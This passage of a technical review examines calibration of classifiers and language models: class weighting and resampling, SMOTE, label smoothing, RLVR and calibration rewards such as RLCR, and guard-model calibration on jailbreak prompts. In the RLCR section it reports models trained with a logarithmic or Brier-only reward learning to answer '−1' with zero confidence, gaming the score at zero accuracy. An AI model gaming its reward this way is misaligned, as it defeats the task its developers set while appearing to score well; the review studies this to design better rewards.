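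A few of the study's other figures look wrong. XGBoost's predictions of weekly low blood sugar appear well calibrated on the original data, but their Brier score is 0.138. A constant prediction at the stated base rate of 9.6% would score 0.087, so the test data must have had a higher base rate. The model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 even without resampling, as if its developers had already weighted the classes. These problems affect individual rows and don't change the general pattern.

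### Why weights can fade

In the last row of the table, undersampling had its full effect, but random oversampling gave an intercept of −0.91 instead of about −3. Oversampling copies cases, so it acts like a class weight. Its effect was probably smaller here because the model was flexible enough to fit individual training cases.

The rule applies when positive and negative cases have the same features, so the model must give them the same probability. If the model can fit each case separately, the best prediction for a harmful message is 1, whether its weight is 1 or 99.

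Undersampling still has an effect in such a model because it removes information. For example, one method gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. Copying a positive case twenty times doesn't change the labels this method assigns, because the most similar case stays the same. Deleting nineteen out of twenty negative cases changes many of the labels, because the most similar remaining case is more often positive.

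In neural networks, a class weight also affects how fast the predictions move, so it matters most early in training. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the weights faded as training continued and that L2 regularisation restored part of it.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model has one input x and the logit kx + c. It trains on a harmful message at x = 1 with a weight of 99 and a harmless message at x = −1 with a weight of 1. Both k and c start at zero, and training lowers the loss in tiny steps. The table shows how the prediction for a new message at x = −0.5, which resembles the harmless one, changes during training. Training time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

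| Training time | Where the weighted model predicts 0.5 | New message, weighted | New message, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = −0.74 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 100 | x = −0.30 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | x = −0.19 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The unweighted model predicts 0.5 at x = 0 throughout training. The point where the weighted model predicts 0.5 starts far from x = 0 and slowly moves back towards it, so the predicted class of the new message changes from "harmful" to "harmless". The weight keeps adding about the same amount to the logits, but the logits grow without limit, so this addition affects the predicted class less and less.

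The example also shows how dividing the odds by 99 can make predictions worse. At a training time of 100, the weight has multiplied the new message's odds by only about 3. Dividing those odds by 99 lowers the predicted probability from 0.18 to 0.002, far below the 0.07 that the model would have predicted without weights. The weight has multiplied the odds by about 99 at the harmful training message and by 1 at the harmless one, so no single divisor corrects every prediction.

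A developer can test the correction on held-out data with the original class proportions. If 1% of the held-out messages are harmful but the corrected probabilities average 0.2%, the correction is too strong. By fitting Platt scaling to the logits on the same data, the developer can estimate the size of the shift instead of assuming it, but Platt scaling can't undo a shift that varies between inputs.

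### Weights and resampling in tree ensembles

Liu compared class weights with resampling, using random forests and gradient boosting on five public tabular datasets with between 1.9 and 70 negative cases for every positive one. The table gives averages over the datasets, both kinds of model and ten random seeds. The ECE here compares the predicted probability of the positive class with how often that class occurs.

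| Treatment | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Class weights barely changed the ECE, and Liu concludes that the harm to calibration comes from altering the training data rather than from rebalancing the loss. But class weighting and undersampling have the same ideal minimiser, so a model that reached it would be similarly miscalibrated under either method.

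Another possible explanation is the random forest's settings, which let its trees keep splitting until each final group of training cases contained only one class. Such a group gives a probability of 0 or 1 whatever the weights are. Weights can still influence where a tree splits, but they cannot shift the probabilities in the way the rule describes. The result supports using class weights with this kind of forest, but it doesn't show that they are safe in a logistic regression or in a neural network that stops training before it fits every case.

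The average for undersampling depends heavily on one dataset, in which only 34 of 2,417 cases are positive. Undersampling raised the ECE there from 0.008 to 0.395, while class weights raised it only to 0.009. On the other four datasets, the average ECE was about 0.13 with undersampling and 0.06 for the untreated models.

Liu attributes the extreme value mainly to the small number of cases left for training, about 50. As evidence, Liu trained a forest on a random sample of the same size and got an ECE of 0.397. But this sample was also balanced, so the test effectively repeated the undersampling. The change in class proportions alone could explain the result, since the rule turns a probability of 0.014 into 0.5.

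Liu did not apply Platt scaling to the untreated models, so the low ECE after SMOTE and Platt scaling is not evidence in favour of SMOTE. Much of the error that Platt scaling removed was probably there before SMOTE, since the untreated gradient boosting model had an ECE of 0.082 and the untreated random forest 0.023. SMOTE raised the AUC by 0.017 on average, in contrast to the results with logistic regression. The gain disappeared in the version with Platt scaling, which had to set aside 30% of the training data.

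The study is a small preprint by a single researcher. It describes the census dataset "adult" inconsistently, first as cut to 8,000 rows and later as having about 18,700 training cases.

### Why the analytic correction fails after SMOTE

SMOTE picks a case from the rare class and one of its nearest neighbours in that class, then creates an artificial case at a random point between them. If two patients with a disease have blood sugar levels of 8 and 12, an artificial patient might have a level of 9.2.

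Liu used SMOTE to balance the classes for gradient boosting, then divided the predicted odds by the original class ratio, as one would after undersampling. This did not significantly change the average ECE, which went from 0.090 to 0.096, but on the census dataset ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing step function to held-out data, reduced the average to 0.026.

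Liu hypothesizes that the correction fails because SMOTE also changes the distribution of the rare class's features. The prediction for a new patient can rise sharply in a region that SMOTE has filled with synthetic cases but barely change elsewhere, so no single factor can correct both predictions.

The fading effect is a second possible explanation. SMOTE raised the ECE of gradient boosting only from 0.082 to 0.089, so it probably multiplied most predicted odds by far less than the full class ratio. On the census dataset, with 3.2 negative cases for each positive one, the correction turns a prediction of 0.30 into 0.12, which is far too low if SMOTE had hardly changed that prediction.

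Andersen and colleagues' results are consistent with SMOTE's effect on calibration depending on the model as well as the data. A logistic regression has a fixed shape and can't fit the artificial cases closely, so it mostly shifts its intercept. For coronary artery disease, SMOTE gave logistic regression a calibration intercept of −2.05, close to the −2.08 that the rule predicts, so dividing the odds by the class ratio would have removed most of the error. Gradient boosting for deaths in intensive care had a calibration intercept of only −0.36 after SMOTE, so dividing its odds by the class ratio of 20.7 would have replaced a small overestimate with a large underestimate.

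### Image collections with many rare classes

Researchers who study class imbalance in image recognition usually use a long-tailed dataset, which has a few common classes and many rare ones. In ImageNet-LT, for example, the 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images each. The test set normally has the same number of images in every class, so the aim is to remove the effect of the training set's class frequencies on the predictions.

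One way to correct for class imbalance is to train with ordinary cross-entropy and then subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) show in *Prior2Posterior* that the class frequencies are often the wrong quantity to use. They measured how strongly a trained network favoured each class by averaging its predicted probabilities over its training images. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, whose largest class had 200 times as many images as its smallest, the average probabilities for the common classes were even higher than those classes' frequencies.

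Their correction subtracts the logarithm of these averages instead. Suppose a class makes up 1% of the training images but gets an average predicted probability of 0.5%. Subtracting ln 0.01 raises its logit by 4.6, while subtracting ln 0.005 raises it by 5.3. Correcting by class frequency would therefore leave the odds of this class too low by a factor of 2.

On the long-tailed CIFAR-100, correcting with class frequencies raised accuracy from 43.4% to 48.7%, and correcting with the network's own averages raised it to 49.6%. The choice between the two corrections matters more for networks trained with logit adjustment, which already removes most of the preference for common classes. On ImageNet-LT, subtracting the class frequencies from such a network's outputs lowered its accuracy because it corrected for the same imbalance twice. Subtracting the network's own averages instead raised accuracy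 from 53.8% to 54.7%.

Bhat and colleagues show that a trained network can favor some classes more or less than theory predicts, and that a correction based on theory alone can overshoot. They report accuracy but no calibration error, so their experiments don't show that the corrected probabilities are right. These probabilities also apply to a population with equal class sizes, so they would be too high for rare classes in the original population.

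In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained three networks on 962 images of cervical cells in four classes, the largest with 612 images and the smallest with 74. They sampled rare classes more often during training, which has the same ideal minimiser as class weighting. The ECE was between 7.3% and 8.5%, and temperature scaling reduced it to between 0.4% and 1.3%.

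The sampling probably did not cause most of the initial error. The best network classified 99.7% of the images correctly, so overconfidence could explain at most 0.3 percentage points of its 7.3% ECE, and nearly all of the error was underconfidence. When classes are this easy to tell apart, most true class probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so multiplying the odds, as the sampling does, hardly changes them. Albzour and Lam trained no network without the sampling, so their study cannot measure its effect.

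### A heart-failure model that overestimates deaths

Clinical researchers still commonly use resampling and weighting, sometimes together. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, followed 572 patients at a hospital in Vietnam, 53 of whom died there. They trained six models, all logistic regressions or tree ensembles. They used SMOTE and also weighted the classes where a model allowed it, for example through a setting in boosting programs that gives positive cases extra weight.

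All six models overestimated the risk of death in the test set of 143 patients, with calibration intercepts from −1.00 to −1.91. The random forest ranked patients best, with an AUC of 0.846, but its intercept was −1.28. When it predicted a 30% risk of death, the actual risk was about 11%. Its Brier score was 0.101 (lower is better). A constant prediction at the base rate would have scored 0.083, which none of the six models beat.

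An established risk score, which uses seven routine facts such as age and blood pressure, had an intercept of −0.10 and a Brier score of 0.073. Its AUC of 0.817 did not differ significantly from the random forest's.

Only 13 patients in the test set died, so these figures are imprecise. The standard error of each intercept is about 0.3 or more, which is small enough to establish that the models overestimated risk but too large to rank them by how much. The AUC comparison is also inconclusive because so few patients died.

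Overfitting was probably a problem in addition to imbalance correction. Four of the models had calibration slopes of about 0.50 or less, and the training set had only about 40 deaths for 31 predictors. But Hoang and colleagues also trained models with a weaker correction or none. These had better calibration intercepts and essentially the same discrimination, which is good evidence that the correction caused much of the overestimation. They recommend using the models to rank patients, and recalibrating them before relying on the probabilities.

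Readers of other studies may not be able to tell whether a model has this problem. For example, Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026) used class weights to train a model whose web application shows clinicians a patient's risk of death as a percentage. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* reports neither a calibration intercept nor a calibration curve for the model.

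## Experiments on language models trained with rewards or smoothed labels

A language model that answers questions can give at least three different probabilities, and a training step can distort one without distorting another.

A language model's softmax gives the probability of each possible next token. If a multiple-choice question asks for a single letter, the probability of that letter is also the probability of the answer. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compared these probabilities with accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

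Semantic confidence is the probability that a model gives an answer with a particular meaning, however it is worded. A model can answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of the answer can't be read from a single token. Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 0.7.

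Stated confidence is a number, such as "0.7", that the model writes as ordinary text in its reply, so it need not match either of the other probabilities. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to state calibrated confidences. The three 2026 studies described below also measure stated confidence.

### Why next-token training can calibrate answers

Training on next tokens with cross-entropy explains only why next-token probabilities might be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why semantic confidence might also be calibrated using the assumption described earlier, that training leaves no easy improvements to the loss.

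Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its expected cross-entropy loss by about 0.023 per question by making every phrasing of its most likely answer less probable, until the answer's total probability fell to 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, as with two-class models, semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss.

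A model writes one token at a time, so it would have to make this adjustment through its next-token probabilities. In the example, it would multiply the probability of each possible next token by 1 − 0.357g, where g is the chance that a reply continuing with that token gives the favourite answer, and then rescale the results to sum to one. The adjustment is therefore easy to learn only if the model can estimate g before it has written anything. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a hard mathematics problem that the model solves by writing out its reasoning, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet taken.

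The experiments fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, even though they made more mistakes.

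When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Suppose that, for every problem, 30 of 50 sampled solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is then always right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6. (That would be the correct confidence for one solution drawn at random.)

In a further, more direct test of the explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons for five base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. The test doesn't require the correct answers, so it could help predict miscalibration on unlabelled questions.

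### Calibration lost in post-training

After next-token training, developers usually post-train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives the best-known early example of a model losing calibration in this stage. The base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match worse. The result covers only next-token probabilities in one model, and it doesn't show which of the several steps in GPT-4's post-training worsened calibration.

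Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first is the base model. The second had supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy on example replies. The third also had direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Preference training does not use a proper loss, so the theory neither predicts calibration afterwards nor rules it out.

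Many models that reason step by step are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes rewarded replies more likely.

Suppose one answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and another has a 0.4 chance. A model that gives the two answers in these proportions has a calibrated semantic confidence of 0.6 and is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time, so it earns a higher reward, but its semantic confidence is 1. The expected reward is the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so maximising it minimises the average absolute difference between that probability and 1. This absolute difference is not a proper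 loss.

The reward also gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty. It doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so an answer gets the same reward whether the model writes "0.99" or "0.6". Replying "I don't know" gets no reward, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average.

### A reward that makes honesty pay

Damani and colleagues change the reward so that it depends on the stated confidence q. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

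reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a strictly proper loss. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, a model that states q = p still gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0 brings no gain, because the reward is then 0.

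The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it doesn't have this second property. Using it would replace the squared-error term with ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so an honest model's expected reward would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance of being right | RLCR, honest confidence | RLCR, confidence of 1 | Logarithmic score, honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
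| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives a reward of 0, which is more than an honest attempt receives on average when its chance of being right is below about 0.65. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 5 would lower this threshold to about 0.02. No finite reward removes the problem entirely, because the logarithmic score is unbounded, and Damani and colleagues prove that the correctness reward can always outweigh the calibration term only if that term is bounded.

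The test used an artificial task in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The model may also reply "−1" with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to reply "−1" almost every time, which gave it an accuracy of 0% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. The model trained with RLCR made real predictions, with an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02.

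On real factual questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse, though it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than RLCR. But when Damani and colleagues removed the correctness term and rewarded only the Brier score, the model's accuracy fell to zero on these questions too.

### What RLCR changed in practice

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so that the model's answers would often be uncertain. In a separate experiment, they trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

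One baseline is a second language model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. This form of post-hoc calibration requires running two large models. The table gives accuracy and ECE on test questions like those in training and on several datasets from other domains.

| Training | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
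| HotpotQA: none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLVR with second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
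| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR had a far lower ECE than RLVR in every comparison, and its accuracy was similar. The 0.9-point accuracy difference on HotpotQA could easily be due to chance, because the test has only 1,000 questions.

The paper says that ordinary reward training (RLVR) hurts calibration, but the table supports this only outside the training domain. In the training domain, RLVR lowered the ECE of stated confidence. The RLVR model almost always stated a confidence close to 1, so its ECE was roughly its error rate, which fell as the model learned the task.

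RLCR's low ECE in the training domain is little evidence by itself that the model learned something about individual questions, since a model that always stated its average accuracy, 0.621, would have an ECE just as low. That model's Brier score would be 0.235, only slightly worse than the RLCR model's 0.21. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones is clearer evidence, since it was 0.69 with RLCR and 0.50, no better than chance, with RLVR.

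The average ECE of 0.21 in other domains is still large, and it obscures differences between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge where all the models were right about 90% of the time, the RLVR model looked well calibrated only because its usual high confidence matched its accuracy.

In RLCR, the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, so part of the gain could come from this extra reasoning. Damani and colleagues tested this by asking the RLVR model for the same analysis, which lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still reached 0.09 without the analysis, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement. Leaving out the analysis also cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113.

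On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) asks the model to state two confidences, a in its answer and r in its reasoning. It subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward. This penalty is λ₊(a − r)² if the answer is right and λ₋r² if it is wrong, where the weights λ₊ and λ₋ control its size. A right answer earns the most when both confidences are high and equal.

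The table compares the methods after training on mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE.

| Model and test | RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other domains | 47.6%, 0.50 | 46.0%, 0.20 | 47.3%, 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other domains | 47.2%, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.22 | 51.6%, 0.17 |
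| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |
| Llama-8B, other domains | 40.5%, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

RL-ARC was better calibrated than RLCR in all six rows, and more accurate. However, RLCR reduced accuracy more here than in the original experiments. On mathematics it lost 2.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points with the Llama model, whereas Damani and colleagues report a loss of 0.2 points. Lee and Lee used a harder set of tests and ran RLCR themselves, so it is unclear how much of RL-ARC's accuracy advantage would remain against a better tuned RLCR.

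RL-ARC's reward no longer makes honesty the best policy. If both penalties have the same weight λ, the expected reward is highest when

a = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)).

With λ = 1, a model with a 0.5 chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.4. As with focal loss, the optimal confidence is too low, which could offset overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. More accurate answers still earn more, since the highest expected reward, p² / (1 + λp(1 − p)), rises with p, the chance of being right.

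This bias can't be the whole explanation. If only wrong answers carry a penalty, the model does best by always stating r = 0 and a = p, so the ideal answer confidence is unbiased. Yet this version had the lowest ECE in other domains, 0.15 compared with 0.16 for the full method and 0.20 for RLCR. Perhaps the two stated confidences tend to move together during training, so a penalty on one also lowers the other.

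### Learning from the spread of sampled answers

Whether a single answer is right or wrong gives little information about how likely the model was to succeed, so Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use a more detailed target. They sample several answers to each training question and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Platt scaling, fitted on held-out questions, then converts this spread into a probability that the answer is wrong. The model earns a higher reward the closer its stated uncertainty is to this probability. This trains the model to state a calibrated uncertainty, related to its semantic confidence, without sampling many answers for each new question.

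They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions and compared the method with a reward based only on the Brier score.

| Reward | ECE, factual questions | AUC, factual questions | ECE, school mathematics | AUC, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 34.2% | 0.662 | 22.3% | 0.622 |
| Brier score | 15.7% | 0.834 | 33.3% | 0.669 |
| Spread of answers | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

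The new target gave much better calibration and slightly worse ranking. Both methods in this study kept the answers fixed and trained only the stated uncertainty, so the Brier-score model is not a test of RLCR. Keeping the answers fixed protects accuracy but prevents the model from learning to give better answers at the same time. The result for unfamiliar questions comes from one dataset and one model.

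If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its samples show no spread, so the target calls for high confidence. Platt scaling can correct the average error among questions with little spread, but it can't identify which of them the model gets consistently wrong.

### Several answers with a confidence for each

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give three different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. This format suits medical diagnosis, where a doctor may need to consider several conditions.

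They tested the method with Qwen3-8B on medical cases that can have more than one correct diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks. The table compares the method with ordinary RLCR, which the researchers sampled three times to get three answers.

| Task and method | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of first answer | ECE of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
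| Diagnosis, one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, one answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming, one answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming, three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

Models trained to give three answers gave more correct ones on every task, and on the medical cases they used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But their first diagnosis was correct 12 percentage points less often, which matters if a user reads only that one.

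On HotpotQA, the first answer's calibration also became much worse. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right, but the right answer was among the three for only 27% of the questions. The reward penalises this tendency, but training did not remove it, so a proper score in the reward does not guarantee calibrated confidence.

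### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is usually supervised fine-tuning, so developers can apply label smoothing to it directly. Huang and colleagues tuned three base models on three collections of instructions, with and without smoothing (α = 0.1). The table shows the resulting ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

| Instruction data | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
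|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing also lowered the ECE in every case on two other tests, and accuracy never changed by more than about one percentage point. (On one of those tests, the Alpaca results for Mistral and Gemma are identical in every figure, so one set is probably a copying error.)

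Label smoothing hardly changes the relative probabilities of the four answer letters in the ideal model that minimises the loss. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and α = 0.1, it multiplies each token's ideal probability by 0.9 and adds only 0.0000004. These gains must therefore come from how smoothing affects training on limited data, probably by keeping the logits from growing too large.

Huang and colleagues also found that instruction tuning without smoothing made models overconfident on MMLU, even though this training uses cross-entropy. Their result seems to conflict with the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration much less than preference training did. But the two studies measure different probabilities, and cross-entropy can be expected to calibrate a model only on questions that resemble its training data, whereas instruction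 datasets don't look much like multiple-choice exams.

Smoothing helped less in smaller models. Among Llama 3 models tuned on the same data, the improvement was clear with 8 billion parameters but much smaller with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how confident smaller models can become, which leaves less overconfidence for smoothing to correct. The last layer computes the logits from a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden size. If these numbers and the layer's weights are bounded, a small hidden size limits how large the logits can be, and a large vocabulary spreads the probability over more tokens.

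Gemma 2 2B does not fit this explanation well. It has a small hidden size and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident model on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues say that a function in Gemma 2 that caps the logits lets small models become overconfident. But a cap should reduce overconfidence, since it limits how far apart the logits can be. Their results fit the simpler pattern from the ImageNet experiments, where smoothing improved calibration only in a network that was overconfident without it.

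They did not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which label smoothing made worse in image classifiers.

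## Measurements of released image and content-safety classifiers

Most people who use a classifier did not train it, so they need to know how well calibrated the finished model is. Surveys of released models can measure this, but they can't isolate the effect of the training loss. Released models also differ in training data, size and architecture, and any of these could explain why one has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than another.

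### Image classifiers

Results from Guo and colleagues (2017) suggested that more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that this was no longer generally true. Several newer families, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than older networks. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences between families. One network, pretrained separately on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, had an ECE of about 1.8% each time after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was important, but they did not test its effect separately.

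*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six released ImageNet classifiers and found that the three newest were underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the vision transformer. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) had already reported that many leading image models tended to be underconfident.

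A loss that lowers confidence could produce this pattern. An ideal network trained with label smoothing at α = 0.1 would be underconfident by 8.6 points at ConvNeXt's accuracy, close to the measured 9.4. But Hekler and colleagues also list architecture, pretraining data and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) as possible causes, and say separating these causes would require large training experiments.

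The medical results suggest that architecture alone doesn't explain the newer models' calibration. On corrupted ImageNet images, these models' ECE fell as the corruption grew stronger, because the extra mistakes offset their underconfidence. After the researchers retrained ConvNeXt on photographs of skin lesions, its ECE rose with corruption, as it does in older networks.

Temperature scaling can remove this useful offset. For EVA, another of the newer models, a temperature fitted on ordinary images raised ECE on the most heavily corrupted images by 3.4 points.

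### How a language model reports a probability of harm

Many content-safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply is safe. A guard model answers by writing a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, obtain a probability from the logits of these two tokens and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

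P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Suppose the full softmax gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.15 and all other tokens 0.25. The probability of harm is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. The difference z_unsafe − z_safe serves as the logit in a two-class network, so temperature scaling and Platt scaling work as usual.

A general-purpose model can also classify content if it is asked to choose between, say, (A) for harmful and (B) for harmless, but its answers can depend heavily on the format. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested OLMo-2-7B on everyday moral judgements, then swapped the two letters and repeated the test. Before the swap, the model missed 80% of the immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Afterwards, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%.

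Guard models have similar biases toward one label. When Liu and colleagues entered a single space as the prompt, WildGuard gave it a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, while Aegis-Guard Defensive gave it 71%. Such a bias acts like a constant added to the logit.

### Nine guard models

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident, including WildGuard and all three versions of Llama-Guard. The exceptions were MD-Judge and the two Aegis-Guard models.

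The classifiers were worse calibrated on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. ECE ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for the first Llama-Guard. Overconfidence can't explain most of WildGuard's ECE. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that it flags, was 92.8%, so at most 13.4% of its classifications were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than this error rate. Either WildGuard was very underconfident on these prompts, or the ECE and F1 score don't describe the same outputs.

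The researchers also tried temperature scaling, fitting each model's temperature on one set of 450 prompts and using it everywhere. On replies, this lowered the average ECE of eight models, by at most 3.3 points each. It raised the ECE of MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident to begin with, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error more when the temperature was fitted on data more similar to the test data. On the prompts of one benchmark, the first Llama-Guard had an ECE of 28.6% without scaling and 26.0% with the general temperature. Fitting the temperature on 100 examples from the same benchmark reduced the ECE to 19.9%.

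### Test sets that contain only harmful prompts

Two of the seven prompt sets behind these averages contain only harmful prompts, and ECE on such a set can't measure calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated guard model gives 100 prompts a 0.8 probability of being harmful, and 80 of them are. If the test set includes only those 80, the model is right every time with a confidence of 0.8, so its ECE is 0.2. A model that gave every prompt a probability of 1 would have an ECE of zero on the same set.

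This affects Liu and colleagues' conclusion about contextual calibration, a correction that needs no labelled data. The method divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label for an empty prompt, such as a single space, and rescales the results to sum to one. For WildGuard, this multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 199. Liu and colleagues call the method "impressively effective" for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of five of the six models that classify them.

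The table recalculates the averages without the two harmful-only sets. Each cell gives the ECE before and after contextual calibration.

| Guard model | All seven prompt sets | Five sets with both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% → 25.8% | 19.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 22.9% → 20.0% | 20.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 16.1% → 15.4% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
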